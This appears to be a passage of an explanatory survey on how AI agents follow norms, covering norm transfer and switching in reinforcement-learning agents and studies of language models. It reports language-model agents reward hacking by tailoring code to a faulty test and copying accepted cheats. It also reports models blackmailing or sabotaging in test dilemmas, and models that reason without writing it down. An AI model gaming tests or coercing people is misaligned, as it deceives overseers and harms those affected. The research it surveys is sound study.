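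The abstract policy also worked for other goods. When Tomic and colleagues mapped "goods" to a drill, Robby fetched the drill and went to pay for it without further training. They then gave the policy to Forky, a simulated robot in a factory yard, where the goods were a box on a conveyor belt and leaving the box at the hatch of a container counted as paying. Forky moved at half Robby's speed in a larger space, and the belt sometimes had no box on it. Forky still picked up the box and reached the hatch in most games, although the paper gives no success rates. Training the policy in the yard for another 200,000 steps did not improve it, and an agent trained only in the yard had achieved almost nothing after four million steps.

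The transfer was possible because buying a battery and disposing of a box both involve fetching one object and taking it to another. The designers recognised this similarity and provided the mapping. Following the norms was also Robby's whole task, and apart from a tiny deduction for each step, the robot's reward came only from complying. Robby gained nothing by leaving without paying, so the experiment shows that an agent can transfer the skill of following a norm to a new place, but not that it would still comply there if it could gain by breaking the norm.

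### Suspending and restoring a norm

A norm can also change while the agent stays where it is. The ordered restraining bolt can handle this, because it keeps a separate estimate of future violations for every norm. In the weighted sum that determines the agent's choice of action, Neufeld and colleagues give each norm a switch fᵢ(t), which is 1 if norm i is in force at time t and 0 if it isn't:

Q(s, a) + r₁f₁(t)Q₁(s, a) + r₂f₂(t)Q₂(s, a) + …

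A designer suspends a norm by setting its switch to 0, so that the norm's estimate no longer affects the agent's choice. Setting the switch back to 1 restores the norm. The designer may have to recalculate the punishments for the remaining norms, but does not have to repeat the slow computation of the convex hull.

In a test of switching norms during a game, the merchant was forbidden to extract wood, with a calculated punishment of 88.1 points. After 15 steps, a new permission allowed it to extract wood when it was carrying none. The merchant passed the first tree without extracting wood, extracted wood from the second, and obeyed the ban for the rest of the game.

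This works only for norms whose estimates the agent has already learned, and only in the environment where it learned them. A designer can't switch on a norm that played no part in training. Amending a norm causes the same problem. If the merchant's deadline moves from sunset to noon, the violation specification changes, so the agent needs a new automaton and a new estimate.

When a designer lifts a norm, the agent's remaining estimates may still assume that it will obey that norm. Suppose that one road leads to a tree whose wood is worth 50 points, and another to a rock whose ore is worth 10. An agent trained under a ban on extracting wood has learned that the first road earns it nothing. After the designer lifts the ban, the agent would extract the wood if it were already at the tree, but it still takes the road to the rock. It needs more training to find the better route. The paper's theorems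 apply to a fixed set of norms, so they don't rule out this problem.

So far, only tabular agents have used the switch. The self-play cars, which are deep agents, have something similar because their network takes the penalty weights as inputs. Both methods work only for norms that were part of training. Other kinds of system can take on an entirely new norm. The designer of a normative supervisor can add a rule to its program, although blocking actions the agent had planned on can hurt the agent's performance. A language model can be given the new norm in its instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the model would usually comply.

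### When a teammate breaks the rule

An agent that learns by watching others can mistake a habit for a norm. *NormGym* tested this on eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, giving all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as always using the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it mistook the other agents' habitual pauses for rules about queueing and giving way.

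Companions who break a norm can have a much larger effect, even on an agent that knows the norm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct program failed, and instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or it could stop and report the problem. Agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

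Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7 per cent of cases. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check had labelled that code "accepted" if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

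Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. Its acceptance may act as permission by showing what the group tolerates. The cheat may also supply a method, since no honest program could pass. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same code and varied only the accompanying record. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore affects copying, as the first explanation predicts, but most agents copied the cheat even without it, which fits the second. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

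Part of the permission to cheat came from the instructions. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group that had an empty team record and was not told this. A designer who adds a harmless-looking description of how the system grades work may weaken a rule that the same instructions state clearly.

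Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest teammate used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label. If it was already marked as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds, but stayed at 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings.

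The influence of seeing an accepted cheat didn't last long. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those whose record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second problem. The models' weights never changed, so other agents' cheating could affect an agent only through what it was currently reading.

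Susceptibility also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the rates could be quite different in other work.

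A DQN or PPO agent trained from scratch would probably not pick up a violation this way, because nothing in its training teaches it to treat another agent's work as an example to follow, and its policy is fixed once training stops. New agents around it can still cause trouble by creating situations it never trained on, such as a driver who doesn't give way when every driver in the simulator did. If the agent keeps learning, it may also discover that the others no longer punish violations. A language model is flexible enough to adopt a norm from one sentence, so reading another sentence or seeing one cheat accepted can also undermine that norm.

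### Does good conduct carry over to new situations?

Developers also train language models to behave well in general, including in situations that nobody has listed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They measured conduct with fictional dilemmas in which the model works as an autonomous agent and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after further training on different material. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

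| Training material | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 | about 3 |
| More dilemmas with explanations | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 | about 1 |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test had surprisingly little effect. Examples that included reasons worked far better. In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model discussed what to do. Because the model took no action itself, these conversations looked very different from the test, but they were as effective as 28 times as much closely matched material.

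The quality of the reasoning was crucial here too. Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no training.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of conduct, where training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it leaves most problems in place while improving the test score, which makes them harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had changed its methods.

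Other unrelated material also helped. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. More variety in the reinforcement learning helped too. When the researchers added descriptions of unneeded software tools to ordinary conversations about harmful requests, the model's conduct in the dilemmas improved faster. The DQN agents in *NormGym*, by contrast, trained for a million steps in the same café.

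A DQN agent receives only states and rewards, so a designer can give it more varied surroundings but can't explain to it why the norm exists. Language models can be given reasons, but they still need good rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. They also can't rule out harmful conduct in situations their tests don't cover.

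Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious kind of training changed little beyond the test, and they had success with only a few methods, on a limited set of measurements.

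Developers may also find it harder to tell why a model complied. Vaid's agents often justified copying a cheat by citing the accepted label in their written reasoning. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If a model behaves well in a test and leaves no explanation, its developers can't tell from the text whether it applied a principle or recognised the test. They would have to examine activity inside the network, and Lindsey's team is now focusing on methods for doing this.
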